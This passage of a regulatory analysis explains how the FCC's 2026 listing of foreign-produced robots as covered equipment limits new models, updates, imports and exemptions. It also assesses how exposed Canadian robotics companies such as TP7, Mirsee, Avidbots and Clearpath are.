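Changing the robot after 2028 could be harder. If the model became foreign-produced in 2029, it would become covered equipment, and FCC rules bar most modifications to covered equipment without a waiver. The waiver that now allows software updates applies only to models authorized before 28 July 2026, so it would exclude a robot authorized in 2027. The FCC may well extend the waiver or decide that the threshold at the time of application is final, but it has done neither.

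An application late in 2028 would be riskier still. A company can't sell a new model until it has the authorization, so most or all units would reach customers in 2029 or later. That applicant would be safer using the 75% threshold, even if it files while 65% still applies.

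## What is blocked and what can still be sold

The FCC authorizes robot models, not individual machines. A foreign-produced model that had no authorization on 28 July 2026 can't go on sale in the United States without an exemption, even if it is a safer version of one already on the market.

### How a new model gets stopped

Suppose an Ontario company wants to sell a new warehouse robot with a Wi-Fi radio. A laboratory tests the robot, and the company then applies to one of the outside bodies that review certification applications for the FCC. According to the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), an order and set of proposals adopted on 22 July, the company must submit more than the test data. It must also certify in writing that the robot isn't covered equipment, state whether the Covered List names the company itself, and designate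 an agent in the United States to receive legal papers.

The Ontario company can't truthfully sign the certification about its robot, so the process will usually end before anyone looks at the test results. If the company applied anyway, the reviewing body would have to refuse. If the company signed falsely and got the authorization, the FCC could revoke that authorization under an expedited procedure. The agency has also sought fines over false certifications, including the maximum penalty of $730,000 it proposed in 2024 against Eken, a foreign maker of doorbell cameras, over what Eken had certified about its US agent.

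Using a Wi-Fi module that the FCC has already authorized probably doesn't exempt a new robot from the ban. Normally, a manufacturer can put such a module into a larger product without having the radio authorized again. In July, before it listed robots, the FCC asked whether this lets products in listed categories avoid the authorization process altogether, and it proposed requiring full certification for all drones and routers. But under its 2022 rules, covered equipment can't use the exemptions from authorization, so a robot maker that relied on the module's approval would be taking a serious risk.

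Without an authorization, the company can't market the robot. The FCC's definition of marketing includes leasing, advertising, and importing or shipping a product in order to sell or lease it, so the company can't rent the robot out by the month either. Online sales will also become easier to police, because online marketplaces will have to display the FCC ID, the code that identifies a certified device. Under a timetable that the FCC corrected on 13 August, this requirement starts on 1 March 2027 for products the marketplaces sell or handle themselves, and on 1 June 2027 for most other listings by large sellers.

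In the July notice, the FCC (2026) clarified that the extra restrictions on companies named on the Covered List don't apply to robot makers, because the listing identifies robots by where they are produced. The Ontario company can still get authorizations for a fixed arm or any other product outside the listed categories.

### Finished robots that missed the date

Sidley warns that the rules don't protect a robot model that had not yet received its authorization by 28 July, even if the company had spent years developing it and had already filled an American warehouse with it.

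The company could ship those robots back to Canada, sell them in other countries, use some of them for testing, or apply to the Department of War for a Conditional Approval. It can't sell them to American businesses, even though they crossed the border before the ban.

Sidley advises companies to check each model by its FCC ID. A manufacturer may sell two generations of a robot under similar names but have an authorization only for the older one.

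### What stays lawful

Companies can sell any number of units of a previously authorized model. The authorization has no expiry date and stays valid unless someone withdraws, revokes or terminates it, or a later rule affects it. Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* confirms that companies may also keep producing these models, so the exemption isn't limited to units that existed on 28 July. Customers can keep using robots they have already bought.

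Robert Little, a former robotics strategy chief at the components company Novanta, told Manufacturing Dive (2026) that foreign makers of warehouse robots can sell their old models while they consider opening an American factory. If they decide a factory isn't worth the cost, he expects them to keep selling the old models, leaving US customers without the new ones.

The federal government can buy robots that have no FCC authorization. US communications law has an exception for equipment used by the government, and the FCC's import rules accordingly allow unauthorized devices that are exclusively for US government use. A Canadian company could therefore sell a new four-legged inspection robot to a federal agency but not to a private power company. Because the use must be exclusively federal, a city fire department wouldn't seem to qualify, and neither would a defense contractor buying robots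 for its own factory. The FCC has proposed extending the exception to equipment imported to develop products solely for federal use.

### Software updates and replacement parts

Manufacturers routinely alter products after approval. The FCC allows some of these alterations, called permissive changes, without a completely new authorization. A Class I change doesn't degrade the characteristics the manufacturer reported to get approval, and it generally needs no filing. A Class II change does degrade them, though the device must still meet the FCC's minimum requirements. The manufacturer must submit test results and wait for acceptance before marketing the modified device.

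In October 2025, the FCC barred permissive changes to covered equipment. The robot listing would therefore have stopped manufacturers from changing the design or software of any foreign-produced robot on the US market, even to fix a security flaw, although poor cybersecurity was one of the two reasons for the listing.

The FCC avoided this by issuing a waiver on the same day as the listing. *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows software and firmware updates in both classes "at least until January 1, 2029", provided that they "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers". These include all updates that keep a device working, such as security patches and changes for compatibility with a new operating system. The ordinary requirements for Class II changes still apply.

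It is less clear whether a manufacturer can use the waiver to add features. An update that stops a robot from hitting shelves plainly mitigates harm, but the manufacturer would have trouble describing an update that lets the same robot carry a new type of pallet as harm reduction or continued functionality. The manufacturer could argue that navigation software with no effect on radio emissions was never a permissive change. The FCC hasn't accepted that argument for robots, and its notice treats software updates in general as changes that may need the waiver. This matters because much of a modern robot's improvement after sale comes from new software.

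The waiver does not cover hardware changes. If a supplier stops making a robot's camera or radio chip, the manufacturer may need a separate waiver before building the robot with a different part. Wiley notes that a manufacturer, its customer or a trade association can apply, and that the FCC has routinely granted such waivers for routers.

The router cases give some idea of what a robot maker would have to show. In May 2026, the FCC partly granted AT&T's request to let its suppliers make two types of hardware change (*AT&T Services, Inc. Petition for Expedited Waiver*, 2026). In June, the FCC (2026) let the router maker Sercomm replace memory chips that were in short supply and other parts that had gone out of production. The waiver didn't allow Sercomm to improve the router's performance, market the result as a different model, or swap an American part for a foreign one. These waivers last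 a year.

Robot makers will probably find waivers harder to get than Wiley's word "routinely" suggests. The FCC justified the router waivers partly by the need to keep broadband equipment available, and few robot makers can point to a comparable public need. The ban on improving performance is also awkward, because the replacement for an old camera is often a better one. The manufacturer might have to limit the new camera's resolution in software to qualify.

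Companies whose robots are legally domestic face a different restriction, because the July order bars any modification that would turn an authorized device into covered equipment. The order's examples are about drones, but the rule is general. A company with an authorization for an Ohio-built robot can't keep using it after moving production to Ontario, or after replacing so many American parts with foreign ones that the robot fails the domestic-content test.

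### How an older model ages

The table follows an invented Ontario company, Tamarack Robotics, which sells a warehouse robot called the T1 and has developed a successor, the T2. The events after 2026 are hypothetical.

| Date | What happens | What Tamarack can do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The FCC authorizes the T1 | Sell the T1 in the United States |
| 28 July 2026 | The FCC lists foreign-produced robots while 30 T2s sit in Ohio awaiting authorization | Keep selling the T1, but not the T2 |
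| February 2027 | Engineers find a security flaw in the T1 | Send customers a patch under the update waiver |
| September 2027 | A supplier stops making the T1's camera | Use up its stock of cameras and ask for a hardware waiver |
| January 2028 | The FCC grants a one-year waiver like those for routers | Fit an equivalent camera |
| 1 January 2029 | The update waiver ends, if the FCC hasn't extended it | Keep selling the T1, but without further patches |

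Tamarack can go on selling the T1 indefinitely, but it can't keep the robot competitive. By 2029, it would be offering American warehouses a design from 2025 or earlier, while customers in Canada and Europe could buy the T2. If the update waiver also ended, many buyers would probably refuse a networked machine that its maker couldn't legally patch.

An extension seems likely. For drones, the FCC first waived the restriction until January 2027 and only for Class I changes, then in May 2026 extended the waiver to 2029 and added Class II changes. It also has little reason to leave thousands of robots with known security holes. Parts are the more serious problem. Tamarack could buy several years' supply of cameras and radio chips before production stops, but that would tie up money and require the company to guess how many robots it will sell.

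### Robots for research and testing

An American laboratory can still import a foreign robot that has no authorization. Current rules let an importer bring in up to 4,000 units of a model to test whether it complies with FCC rules, develop a product or judge whether it suits the market. The FCC's Office of Engineering and Technology can approve more. These rules treat covered equipment the same as other devices, which the FCC regards as a loophole.

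The FCC has proposed to cut the import limit for covered equipment from 4,000 units of a model to 40, reasoning that 4,000 is far more than testing requires. The proposal would also end imports meant to judge whether a covered product suits the market, since no one can sell such a product. The office could still approve larger numbers, and the FCC is asking whether even 40 is too many.

Forty robots of one model would be enough for most university laboratories. A Canadian manufacturer is more likely to reach the limit when testing a large fleet in a customer's warehouse. Even under the current limit, it should be careful about charging the customer, because a paid trial could count as a lease and therefore as marketing.

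A laboratory that is allowed to import a robot may still not be allowed to operate it. Wiley points out that a separate rule generally prohibits operating unauthorized radio devices, with limited exceptions. These include some trade-show demonstrations and evaluation during development, and the FCC has asked whether they should still apply to covered equipment. It is also considering whether to exclude covered equipment from the rule that lets a person import up to three devices of certain kinds for personal use.

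### The pending rules

The proposed 40-unit limit is part of a much larger rulemaking. The FCC (2026) published the proposals in the Federal Register on 7 August, with comments due by 8 September and replies by 21 September. It later extended the reply deadline by seven days, but not the deadline for initial comments (FCC, 2026). There was no sign of final rules by early December 2026, so the 4,000-unit limit still applied.

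Some of the proposals would help companies with older models. The FCC wants to make the waiver for software updates permanent, and it has asked whether to allow minor hardware replacements too. A manufacturer could then swap one component for another in the same position, under conditions much like Sercomm's.

The draft wording may not achieve this for robots. One clause in the FCC's corrected version of 13 August would allow software updates only for equipment listed by company, not for equipment listed by place of production. Taken literally, it would let Huawei patch an old device but not let Tamarack patch the T1. A neighboring section has no such limit and would also allow hardware updates, and the FCC says in its explanation that the permanent waiver should apply to "all already-authorized covered equipment". The narrower clause is probably a mistake, but the FCC kept it when correcting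 the surrounding text.

In one sentence of its proposal, the FCC proposes a general ban on marketing equipment that it approved before adding it to the Covered List. Applied to robots, this would end sales of every older foreign-produced model. The FCC most likely doesn't intend a blanket ban, since it describes the benefit of the marketing changes as keeping new models out, and its import proposal would continue to admit covered equipment with a valid authorization. Companies with older models still need to check the final text.

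The FCC has also asked whether authorizations should expire, perhaps after ten years. Covered equipment couldn't get a new authorization, so an expiry date would make the T1's indefinite approval temporary. But the FCC wrote that the change would have "prospective effect", which may mean that it wouldn't apply to existing authorizations. It left open whether owners could keep using a device after its authorization expired.

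### Could the FCC withdraw older approvals?

The FCC can already act against a previously authorized model in two ways. It can revoke the authorization, which now usually requires the same slow procedure as revoking a radio station's license. The agency has proposed a faster procedure and suggested that public safety might justify using it for covered equipment. The FCC can also leave the authorization in place but prohibit further imports and marketing, in which case owners can keep using what they have bought.

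Before the FCC can ban imports and marketing, it has to publish a proposal that identifies the products and assesses the security risk and the economic and supply-chain effects. It first proposed such a ban on 27 March 2026, for older equipment from companies named on the Covered List. It adopted the ban on 26 June, effective 16 July.

Drones are a closer comparison, because the FCC listed them by place of production, as it did robots. According to Akin Gump's *FCC Seeks Comment on Limiting Continued Importation and Marketing* (2026), the agency opened two proceedings in July against drones it had already authorized. The FCC's proposal of 21 July (2026) would end imports and marketing of foreign-produced drones it considers "military-grade". A drone qualifies if it has any one of seven features, which include a takeoff weight of at least 55 pounds (25 kg), the ability to spray pesticides,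 a thermal camera, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with a laser) and the ability to fly in a coordinated swarm. Docking stations count too. The ban wouldn't apply to federal use, product testing or drones with a Conditional Approval.

The FCC hasn't proposed anything similar for robots. If it adapted this list to ground machines, the restrictions could cover much of the market, since many warehouse robots weigh more than 25 kg, use lidar, return to a charging dock and move as a coordinated fleet. Pillsbury sees the drone proposal as evidence that the FCC is willing to restrict approvals it has already given. But much of the case against the drones rests on what they could do from the air, such as spreading chemicals over a crowd, so it applies only partly to robots. American warehouses that depend on foreign robots could also point to the economic harm from restrictions, which the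 FCC has to consider.

The FCC has not yet finalized its drone proposal. It refused three requests to extend the 2 September comment deadline, citing national security (FCC, 2026). On 1 December, *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban* still described the restrictions as proposed (Timm, 2026).

The drone proposal came seven months after the drone listing, and the robot listing was only four months old at the start of December. A Canadian company can reasonably plan to sell its older models for now, but keeping a large stock of them in the United States would be unwise. When the FCC banned the older equipment from named companies, the ban took effect ten days after publication because a longer delay would have encouraged importers to rush in more shipments.

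## How a company can apply for an exemption

A company that wants to sell a new foreign-produced robot in the United States has to persuade the Department of War that the robot doesn't pose the risks named in the July determination. If it succeeds, the department grants a Conditional Approval, and the FCC must then exempt the robot from the Covered List. The company still needs an ordinary equipment authorization before it can sell the robot.

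### From filing to decision

The company emails its application to the FCC as a machine-readable PDF, according to Morgan Lewis. Only the Department of War, not the FCC, can approve an application for robots. For drones, the FCC forwards applications to both the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security.

A corporate officer has to certify that the application is complete and accurate, and that the company will promptly disclose any material change. For a start-up, a material change could be a new investor or battery supplier. Missing information can delay an application or lead to a refusal. The department can also ask for more information, and Fenwick warns that there may be several rounds of questions. The guidance sets no time limit for the review, and the ban continues to apply while the company waits.

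Applications close on 1 January 2028. According to Sidley, a company that misses the date can no longer apply for an individual exemption. This is a problem for a company planning a 2030 launch, which can't list the parts and suppliers of a robot it hasn't designed. It might get around this by asking for approval of a class of robots. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* gives the robots made by one named company as an example of a class, so a single approval could in principle cover later models. The government could also postpone the deadline. In July, it extended two temporary exemptions for drones by a year.

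### What the company has to disclose

The application starts with ownership and control. In Morgan Lewis' account of the guidance, the company must provide:

- its full ownership structure, including parents, subsidiaries, affiliates and joint ventures;
- every beneficial owner with at least 5% of the equity;
- its directors and senior executives, with their nationality and country of residence;
- any ownership, influence, financing or material support from a foreign government.

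A Canadian company that has received a federal research grant or a loan from a state-owned development bank would probably have to report it, because Canada's government is a foreign government from the US perspective. Nothing in the published requirements disqualifies a company for receiving such support.

The next part covers the robot and its supply chain:

- a detailed bill of materials and the country of origin of every component;
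- where the company designs, manufactures, assembles and tests the robot;
- where the onboard software and firmware come from, who owns the intellectual property and who is responsible for software updates;
- how much of the supply comes from each country, by value and by production volume;
- suppliers that the company can't easily replace, and its plans in case one of them fails.

The company must also explain why it doesn't already make the robot in the United States, why it chose foreign suppliers and whether there are alternatives. The reason will often be cost, but that is a weak argument because the determination treats dependence on foreign suppliers as a security risk in itself.

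### The plan to manufacture in the United States

The last part of the application is a "detailed, time-bound plan" to establish or expand US production of the robot. The company first describes its existing US operations, including its facilities, number of employees and the percentage of components it assembles there. It then sets out its capital spending, financing and other investments over the next one to five years. The company must also state how many people it expects to hire, how many square feet of factory space it will add and when it will reach each milestone.

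Sidley notes that the guidance for routers didn't require the hiring, floor space and investment figures. The company must also put a person or office in charge of the plan and send the department a quarterly report, which the department can compare with the original promises.

Suppose Tamarack Robotics, the invented Ontario company, wants approval for its new T2 warehouse robot. It promises to spend $2 million, lease 20,000 square feet in Ohio by March 2028 and hire 25 people by September 2028. If the building is late and Tamarack has hired only ten people by then, it must report the shortfall to the department that can end its approval.

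An applicant that knowingly violates the terms of its approval, or materially misrepresents information to the government, loses the approval and can never apply again. Morrison Foerster adds that other penalties may apply. The word "knowingly" may protect a company whose factory is late for reasons it can't control, but the rule for drones is stricter. In August, the FCC (2026) said that a drone approval ends if the company fails to follow its plan, and did not mention intent. The department's decisions on robots are final, and only the department can revise them. Tamarack would be wise to promise only what it can already finance and to leave room for delays.

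Losing an approval could also hurt existing customers. If the T2 went back on the Covered List in 2029, Tamarack might be unable to send security patches to T2s already working in American warehouses, because the current waiver for software updates covers only models authorized before the ban.

### Can a company get approval without moving production?

The FCC didn't respond when Smith asked whether a company could get approval without moving its operations to the United States. The published requirements suggest that a company can keep its Canadian factory but must also commit to making the robot in the United States.

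The plan is to "establish or expand" American manufacturing. Neither Morgan Lewis nor Sidley mentions any requirement to close a foreign plant or move a minimum share of production. Morgan Lewis describes the approval as a transition in which a company can keep getting authorizations while it builds up US manufacturing. If that is right, Tamarack could supply American customers from Ontario until its Ohio line was ready, and keep using the Ontario factory for Canada and Europe afterward.

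It is unclear how much of the work would eventually have to happen in Ohio. The department might accept final assembly alone, or it might want enough American parts for the robot to pass the domestic content test.

The department could arguably approve a robot with no American production. The FCC notice of 28 July exempts any robot or class of robots that the department finds "does not pose such risks", and this wording doesn't mention factories. The requirement for a manufacturing plan comes from the separate guidance on applications, so the department may be free to relax it for a low-risk product from an ally.

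Evidence from practice suggests otherwise. Drone approvals now last only as long as a company "abides by the onshoring plan outlined in its Conditional Approval application". That condition covers every approved drone maker, including the European ones, so each presumably has a plan. Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*, published almost three months after Smith's article, also says that applicants must commit to a plan for making the product in the United States.

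People outside the government can't easily check what the successful applicants promised. Wiley's *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* (2026) noted in March that the FCC hadn't published details of the first drone applications. The plans could range from a large factory to a few people assembling kits. A modest commitment may be enough for a Canadian company, but one that doesn't plan to manufacture in the United States can't count on approval.

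### Who has received approval

By 9 September 2026, the Department of War had approved products from 40 companies, according to a list from the FCC (2026). Only one company, Sweden's Husqvarna, got approval for robots.

| Product | Added to Covered List | First approval | Days between | Companies approved by 9 September | How long approvals last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and drone parts | 22 December 2025 | 17 March 2026 | 85 | 18 | No end date, if the company follows its plan and the product passes updated vetting |
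| Routers | 23 March 2026 | 14 April 2026 | 22 | 21 | About 18 months |
| Robots | 28 July 2026 | 9 September 2026 | 43 | 1 | No end date given |

The first approvals came quickly by the standards of a national security review. The FCC doesn't publish filing dates, so the table's day counts show roughly the longest the first successful applicants could have waited. They aren't a reliable guide for later applicants. The Taiwanese company ASUS got its router approval almost six months after the router listing, but it may have applied late or waited months for a decision.

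One robot maker received approval in six weeks, compared with three router companies and no drone companies in the same amount of time. One company is too small a sample to show how the department will treat robots in general. Vacuum Wars cautions that Husqvarna's approval applies only to its four mowers. The FCC adds new approvals to a list on its website.

Companies from allied countries have done reasonably well. The drone approvals include Air6 of Austria, Verity of Switzerland and ABZ Innovation of Hungary. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Expands Conditional Drone Approvals Under Covered List* (2026) presented Air6's approval in May as an opening for selected European systems. Nokia of Finland and several Taiwanese companies have router approvals. Many of the other router approvals went to American companies, such as Netgear, SpaceX and Amazon's subsidiary eero.

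None of the 40 companies appears to be Canadian, but that may be because no Canadian company applied. The FCC's list contains only approvals, so the number of refusals and the success rate are unknown. The list does show that foreign-owned companies can be approved.

Sidley considers the robot process narrower than the others, partly because the Department of Homeland Security has no power to approve robots. That difference has mattered little so far because the FCC attributes the drone and router approvals to the Department of War, which can also approve robots.

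Several router makers started with a few models and got broader approvals later. Calix, an American supplier of broadband equipment, had one router approved on 6 May, four more on 1 June and two product families on 24 July. Sagemcom, a French company, expanded its approvals from five models to a whole class in seven weeks. A Canadian robot maker could similarly apply for its most important new model first and request a class approval later. It would have to make both requests before the 2028 deadline.

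The length of an approval matters to a company that is building a factory. Drone approvals originally ran to the end of 2026, but the department removed that end date in July. Router approvals last about 18 months, and makers that want an extension must report their progress on the manufacturing plan. The FCC gave no end date for Husqvarna's mowers, which is encouraging, but it didn't publish the conditions.

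### Group exemptions and the Intel waiver

The drone entry exempts whole groups of products, such as toy drones, so their makers don't have to apply individually. The first of these exemptions came only 16 days after the drone listing.

The robot entry in the FCC's September list had no group exemption, and Wiley's October roundup doesn't mention one. Sidley points out that ground robots have no equivalent of the Pentagon's list of vetted drones. A Canadian company that already sells a robot to the US military therefore gets no automatic exemption for civilian sales, though it could mention its military sales in its application. No drone exemption is for a particular country, so an exemption for Canada would be a new step and a matter for diplomacy.

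Intel's one-year waiver of 22 October came from the FCC, not the Department of War. The FCC said the waiver would prevent "potential disruptions" in semiconductor manufacturing for Intel's customers (Collins, 2026, *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices*). Wiley describes a waiver from the same week, apparently Intel's, as the first to allow hardware changes to a robot model that the FCC had already authorized. A Canadian company could use it as a precedent for replacing a discontinued part in an older model, especially if an important American customer supported the request. The waiver doesn't help companies launch new models.

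### The burden on start-ups and large manufacturers

The guidance makes no allowance for small companies. A large manufacturer probably has trade lawyers and detailed records of its suppliers, and it may have an American plant it can expand. A start-up may have to hire outside lawyers, and the few engineers trying to finish its robot may also have to ask every supplier where its parts come from.

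Applying could be hard for companies like TP7 AI Robotics, a start-up with roots in Vancouver that has a laboratory in Boston but doesn't manufacture there. Hadley Fox, its co-founder and chief technology officer, told Smith that its mobile robots had no FCC authorization, so the ban applies to them. The company was just starting to introduce the robots to American factories through pilot programs.

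TP7 buys much of its hardware overseas, including from China. Fox was looking for other suppliers but said TP7 couldn't match the Chinese prices. In an application, TP7 would have to list the Chinese parts and explain why it uses them. It would also need a plan for an American production line, though it was incorporated only in 2024 and hasn't moved beyond pilots.

That production line costs a small company more per robot. Suppose the line costs $2 million, spread over five years. If the company sells 100 robots a year in the United States, the line adds $4,000 to the cost of each one. For a competitor that sells 2,000 a year, the same line would add $200. A larger company would need a larger line, but it could still spread the costs of legal fees and quarterly reporting over more sales.

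Financing is probably the hardest part. Investors will want to know that a start-up can sell in the United States before they pay for a factory there, but the department wants to see how the company will pay for the factory before it allows those sales. Investors could commit money on the condition that the exemption is approved. Under the guidance, companies list planned as well as committed spending, so this might be acceptable, but the department could reasonably give it less weight than money the company already has.

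Young or small companies such as ScoutDI of Norway and Parallel Flight Technologies of California have won approval under the drone guidance, but Sidley considers the robot process more demanding. A start-up also has more to lose from a mistake. If the department barred Husqvarna from reapplying, the company would still have its chainsaws and its other markets, but a company with one robot and mostly American customers might not survive.

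## The Canadian companies affected

The ban is most serious for Canadian companies that have a new ground robot almost ready and were counting on American customers. They include several young companies that make humanoids and factory robots. Many of Canada's best-known established robotics companies are less exposed because they make fixed arms, grippers or software, which the robot listing doesn't cover.

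### The sector in figures

The best available figures on the sector come from the Canadian Robotics Council, a network of more than 130 organizations, and from data commissioned by the federal innovation department. According to the University of Toronto Robotics Institute's *New report and ecosystem data from the Canadian Robotics Council*, 58% of Canada's robotics firms export, and 42% started in the past ten years. Manufacturing robotics is the largest segment. The institute's summary is undated, so these percentages may not describe the sector in July 2026.

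The 58% figure is a poor measure of how many companies the ban affects. It includes firms that export anything to any country, so a company that shipped one gripper to Germany counts as much as one that sells most of its robots in Michigan. The share of firms that export covered robots to the United States must be lower, and could be much lower. But the figure also leaves out start-ups that planned to export but hadn't yet.

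A company's age may matter more. A young company has had little time to get robots authorized, so it is less likely to have an older model it can keep selling while it waits for an exemption.

There appears to be no public figure for the number of robotics firms in Canada, their combined US sales or how many of them make mobile robots. A few companies have disclosed something about their own sales:

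- Vention, a Montreal company that sells automated workstations, earned more than $60 million a year as of October 2025, about 75% of it in the United States, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Robotics supplier to Hershey, 3M says Trump’s new tariffs miss the mark*. That is at least $45 million of American revenue.
- Kinova, which makes robot arms near Montreal, earned 90% of its revenue outside Canada in 2021. Its chief executive gave that figure to Hemmadi (2021), in *Robot maker Kinova moves into industrial automation with $20M from federal fund*, but it covers all export markets.
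- Clearpath Robotics, an Ontario maker of mobile robots, was heading for about $90 million in revenue in 2024, on a forecast in Robotics 24/7's *Rockwell Automation Agrees to Acquire Clearpath Robotics, OTTO Motors*. The forecast isn't broken down by country.

These numbers support the general claim that Canadian robotics companies depend on foreign customers, but none of them measures US sales of new mobile robots, the sales the ban threatens. Only Vention's number covers the American market alone, and the listing barely affects Vention.

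Canadian robotics companies probably can't replace many lost American customers with Canadian ones. Canada ranks only 18th among peer nations in adopting robots, according to the council's data. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported a common view that Canada has strong robotics research but has been slower than some leading economies to use robots in industry.

### The warnings in August

For the 6 August article, Smith interviewed two company executives and two heads of industry groups. Hadley Fox of TP7 AI Robotics, the start-up with unauthorized robots, Chinese parts and its first pilot projects in American factories, gave the most concrete account. TP7 grew out of research backed by the chipmaker Nvidia and SFU VentureLabs, a start-up incubator in Vancouver.

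Fox had expected the Trump administration to extend its protectionism to robots eventually, but that didn't make the supply problem easier to solve. Fox said many of TP7's potential Chinese suppliers used to make parts for electric vehicles and are both fast and cheap.

Changing suppliers might help TP7 get an exemption, but a robot built outside the United States would still count as foreign-produced. Without an exemption, a factory that likes its pilot robot can't buy a fleet.

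The other executive, Matthew Lowe, runs ZeroKey in Calgary, which has sold its AI-based robotics technology to large manufacturers, including carmakers. Lowe objected that the ban would make American factories less competitive, and Smith didn't report any expected loss of sales at ZeroKey. The company is best known for a system that tracks the position of objects indoors, which the listing probably doesn't cover because the equipment doesn't travel by itself. ZeroKey could still suffer if its American customers bought fewer robots.

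Jayson Myers of NGen called the ban "really worrying". Ryan Gariepy of the Canadian Robotics Council thought wider use of robots in Canada could offset the harm to companies' growth. Industry leaders feared that more technology companies would move to the United States.

Both men have reason to argue the industry's case. Gariepy also co-founded Clearpath, so he knows the business well, and Clearpath's industrial division, OTTO Motors, helped start the council. Neither he nor Myers named a company that had lost a sale.

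Global News's report of 8 August includes a picture of Sébastien Méthot, who is probably the Montreal entrepreneur who runs Windo, a company that cleans windows with drones. According to Startupfest's *Sébastien Méthot*, Windo's system combines drones, a purified-water supply, software and training, and has customers in Canada, the United States, Europe and Mexico.

If so, Windo's machines come under the drone listing instead of the robot listing that affects TP7. Windo can keep using and selling previously authorized drones, but a new foreign-made model would need an exemption. The FCC's proposal to end sales of "military-grade" drones could also affect Windo, because one of the listed features is the ability to spray pesticides. A drone that sprays water onto windows might count as military-grade if it could also spray other liquids.

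### Exposure by company

The table covers 14 companies and divisions with Canadian roots. Companies don't always make their products where they are based, so "made in" appears only where there is evidence of production.

| Company | Main products | Location | Position under the robot listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP7 AI Robotics | Mobile factory robots | Vancouver roots, laboratory in Boston | Needs an exemption to start selling |
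| Mirsee Robotics | Humanoids | Made in Canada, based in Cambridge, Ontario | Needs an exemption for its 2027 model |
| AXIBO | Humanoids | Canada | Needs an exemption for its first humanoid |
| Sanctuary AI | Humanoids and robotic hands | Based in Vancouver | Needs an exemption for new humanoids, but not for hands sold alone |
| NIO Robotics | Mobile platforms for surface finishing | Based in Montreal | Probably needs an exemption |
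| Swap Robotics | Sidewalk snowplows | Canada | Probably needs an exemption for new models |
| Avidbots | Self-driving floor cleaners | Based in Kitchener, Ontario | Can sell authorized models, but not new ones |
| Clearpath | Mobile research robots | Made in Ontario | Can sell authorized models, but not new ones |
| OTTO | Factory transport robots | Made in Ontario and Milwaukee | Can sell authorized models, and new US-made ones with enough American parts |
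| Kinova | Medical, assistive and research arms | Made in Quebec | Mostly outside the definition |
| Vention | Automated workstations | Based in Montreal | Mostly outside the definition |
| Mecademic | Small industrial arms | Made in Montreal | Outside the definition |
| Robotiq | Grippers, sensors and workcells | Based in Quebec City | Mostly outside the definition |
| Autonomique | AI software for robots | Based in Montreal and Menlo Park, California | Software alone is outside the definition |

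The entries assume that companies build new models outside the United States unless the table says otherwise.

### Companies with a new robot to launch

The ban's timing is worst for Mirsee Robotics, which had a prototype but not yet the version it hoped to sell in quantity. In March 2026, the company was testing the MH3, the third generation of its humanoid, for use in warehouses and factories. Its chief executive, Tarek Rahim, planned to move to a mass-production model in 2027, according to CP24's *‘More robots than cars’* (2026). Even if Mirsee had an authorization for the MH3, a new production model would normally need its own.

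AXIBO is at an earlier stage. It began by making robotic systems for film productions, then switched to humanoids "designed and built in Canada" (McMaster University, *Alumni Blueprints*). The company raised $12 million and planned to show its first prototype in early 2026, according to The Forge's *Engineering graduates’ robotics startup AXIBO raises $12M* (2025). It raised that money more than a year before the ban, when investors could reasonably assume that a Canadian humanoid could compete in the United States.

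A "made in Canada" label may help both companies with Canadian customers and governments, but in the United States it confirms that their robots are foreign-produced. AXIBO has somewhat more room to adapt than Mirsee because it is further from mass production and could still design its humanoid around American suppliers and an American assembly line. Mirsee would have to change its plans about a year before launch.

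Vancouver's Sanctuary AI, known for its Phoenix humanoid, would face the same restriction on a new humanoid built in Canada. It has also developed robotic hands, which the listing doesn't cover when they are sold separately as components. Selling hands to American humanoid makers would avoid the ban but leave Sanctuary dependent on other companies' robots.

The ban also affects less conspicuous machines. Centech's *NIO Robotics* describes a Montreal start-up that joined the Centech accelerator in summer 2026, just as the ban began. The company is developing mobile platforms that finish surfaces, a job a manufacturer might otherwise give to a fixed arm. Because the platforms are mobile, they probably fall within the ban's definition.

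Swap Robotics makes an electric sidewalk snowplow that also spreads salt. Transport Canada's *Canadian winters? “Snow” problem!* reported that the department paid the company $172,000 for a demonstration near downtown Ottawa, where its robots cleared a 1.7 km route. Being only semi-autonomous doesn't exempt the robots, because remote control is enough to meet the definition. The exclusion for road vehicles doesn't seem to cover a sidewalk plow either.

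### Companies with robots already on the market

Avidbots sells Neo, a self-driving floor cleaner that was on the market years before the ban. The University of Waterloo's *Made by Waterloo* lists it among the region's robotics successes. Avidbots can keep selling any version of Neo that the FCC authorized before 28 July, so the ban doesn't suddenly cut off its American revenue.

The ban will become a problem for Avidbots when it wants to release its next model. Floor-cleaning robots compete on running time, navigation and labor savings, and American rivals such as Tennant can introduce new US-made models while Avidbots keeps selling an old one. Avidbots can probably pay for an exemption application more easily than TP7 can, because it has a product to sell in the meantime.

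The ban could also affect university laboratories, which use Clearpath's research robots as ready-made bases for sensors, arms and computers. If Clearpath launches a successor made at its Ontario factory, American researchers won't be able to buy it as they normally would, though they may still get some units under the import rules for testing and development.

### Clearpath, OTTO and the Milwaukee factory

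Gariepy and the other founders started Clearpath in 2009 as a spinout from the University of Waterloo. The company later launched OTTO Motors to make self-driving robots that carry materials through factories. Rockwell Automation, an American maker of industrial equipment, completed its purchase of both businesses in October 2023. Robots built in Ontario still count as foreign-made despite the American owner, but Rockwell has a robot assembly line in the United States, which most Canadian robot makers lack.

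In October 2025, the first OTTO robots came off a production line at Rockwell Automation's headquarters in Milwaukee. Rockwell's *First Autonomous Mobile Robots Roll Off the Line* describes a 25,000-square-foot production space for assembling the OTTO 600 and OTTO 1200. Clearpath and OTTO were also to continue production in Ontario.

A new OTTO model assembled in Milwaukee would still have to pass the domestic content test, and any parts that Rockwell shipped from Ontario would count against it. But the two current models were in production nine months before the ban, so the FCC had presumably authorized them and Rockwell can keep selling them.

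If a new model fails the test, Rockwell is well placed to seek an exemption because it can base its US manufacturing plan on an existing line. In December 2025, *Rockwell Expands U.S. Manufacturing With OTTO AMRs and New Plant* (Leonida, 2025) reported that the company also intended to build a large new factory in Wisconsin.

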